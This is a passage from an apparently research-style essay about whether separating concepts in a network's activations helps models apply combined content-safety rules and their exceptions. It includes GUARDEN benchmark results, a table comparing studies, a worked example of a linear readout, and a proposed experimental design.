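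The researchers also built a benchmark of 24,000 generated images with violations and 10,000 similar images without them. The rules come from an American food code, New York City's building code, Meta's content standards and the British advertising code. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of violations a system finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Method | Food | Construction | Social media | Advertising | Average |
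|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUARDEN, Gemma 4 26B | 84.4 | 86.4 | 69.0 | 74.9 | 78.7 |
| Separate conditions without the full logic, Gemma 4 26B | 71.7 | 72.1 | 57.9 | 44.2 | 61.5 |
| Rule text in the prompt, Gemma 4 26B | 45.4 | 78.6 | 26.6 | 57.1 | 51.9 |
| Rule text in the prompt, Gemini 3.0 Pro | 75.7 | 81.4 | 39.1 | 70.3 | 66.6 |

Gemini 3.0 Pro had the highest average of the eight larger models tested with the rule text alone. The method in the second row is the most relevant comparison, because it also checks individual conditions but doesn't preserve how the rule connects them. It also finds evidence in the image differently, so the difference in logic may not explain the whole 17-point gap. Removing the step that corrects the programs lowered GUARDEN's score by 27%, almost as much as the 30% drop from removing the checks on relations between objects.

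The system can't handle cases that the written rule leaves out, and it can't reason by analogy with earlier cases, as a human inspector might. It combines the conditions outside the network, so its success doesn't show whether representing concepts separately would lead a network to combine the conditions correctly by itself.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies measured both the geometry of the concepts and a model's behavior on combinations known to be missing from training.

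| Study | Measured geometry | Tested missing combinations | Included interacting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MOSAIC* | No | None reported | No |
| Rozenfeld and colleagues | No | Yes, for the detector | Yes, in program code |
| Joad and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | No | Probably, but the training data is unknown | Yes |
| Han and colleagues | No | New subject areas only | Some facts have this form |
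| *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* | No | Unknown | Yes |
| Kim and colleagues | No | No separately learned rules | Yes, in program code |

A first version could use the five topics from *MOSAIC*. Leaving out one pair of rules and every larger set that contains it would remove 8 of the 31 non-empty subsets from training. Researchers could then measure the angles between the rules' effects on the activations and test behavior on those 8 subsets. These rules only add reasons to refuse, so a fuller test also needs exceptions, as well as training data that give the model some basis for the right answer in the combinations left out of training.

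Similar examples can provide that basis. In the earlier clinician example, the linear readout wrongly refused because no training example showed the exception. Now add a second drug, with training examples both with and without a clinician. Let a₁ and a₂ be 1 when the request concerns drug 1 or drug 2, and let b be 1 when the user is a clinician. If the three directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the readout converges to

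2a₁ + 2a₂ − 2b − 1.

When a clinician asks about drug 1, the score is 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the model correctly complies, even though that combination was missing from training.

The geometry does make a difference if a clinician's presence shifts the activation in one direction for drug 2 and in a new, perpendicular direction for drug 1. What the readout learned from drug 2 then has no effect on drug 1, and the score is 2 − 1 = 1, a wrong refusal. It matters that a clinician shifts the activation in the same way for both drugs, which the angle between the drug and clinician directions alone wouldn't reveal.

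Researchers should therefore measure the activation for the missing combination itself. If z₀, z_A, z_B and z_AB are the average activations with neither concept, only A, only B and both, the relative error of the sum is

‖z_AB − (z_A + z_B − z₀)‖ / ‖z_AB − z₀‖.

In the toy network from the first section, the red square should be at (2, 4). If the network placed it at (3, 2) instead, the error would be 0.62. Researchers would need to measure this error and the angles at several layers, and compare the angles with those for shuffled labels.

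Measurements on one model could show only a correlation. Researchers could test for a causal effect by training many copies of an open model with penalties that make the concepts more or less separate, then comparing copies that are equally accurate on each rule alone. Some copies should have a control penalty of similar strength that leaves the angles between concepts unchanged, because orthogonality penalties can also limit the size of the weight changes.

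Different copies should learn different rules about the same concepts, including "or", "unless", "only together" and "exactly one". The concepts could then have nearly the same geometry across copies while the correct decisions differ. "Exactly one" is especially useful because a network that applied it correctly to missing combinations would have to compute more than a sum.

The behavioral tests should count wrong refusals and wrong answers separately. Otherwise a model that refused everything would look perfect on the missing cases of "only together". The tests should also check whether the model knows the relevant facts and can say which rules apply, so that researchers can tell a failure of knowledge or reading from a failure to combine the rules. They should include related cases outside the exception, because learning an exception can change how the model handles them. Researchers should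 run each test with and without written reasoning, since a model that can't combine rules all at once might be able to combine them in written steps.

Such a study would need many concepts. Eight concepts give 28 pairs, and a correlation across 28 independent pairs would have to be at least 0.37 in magnitude to differ significantly from zero at the 5% level. Pairs that share a concept aren't independent, so the actual threshold is higher.

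If the copies whose concepts were more separate handled more of the missing exceptions correctly, and the control copies didn't, this would be good evidence that separation helps with exceptions. If all copies improved equally after training on exceptions for other drugs, the variety of the training data would be the more likely explanation.
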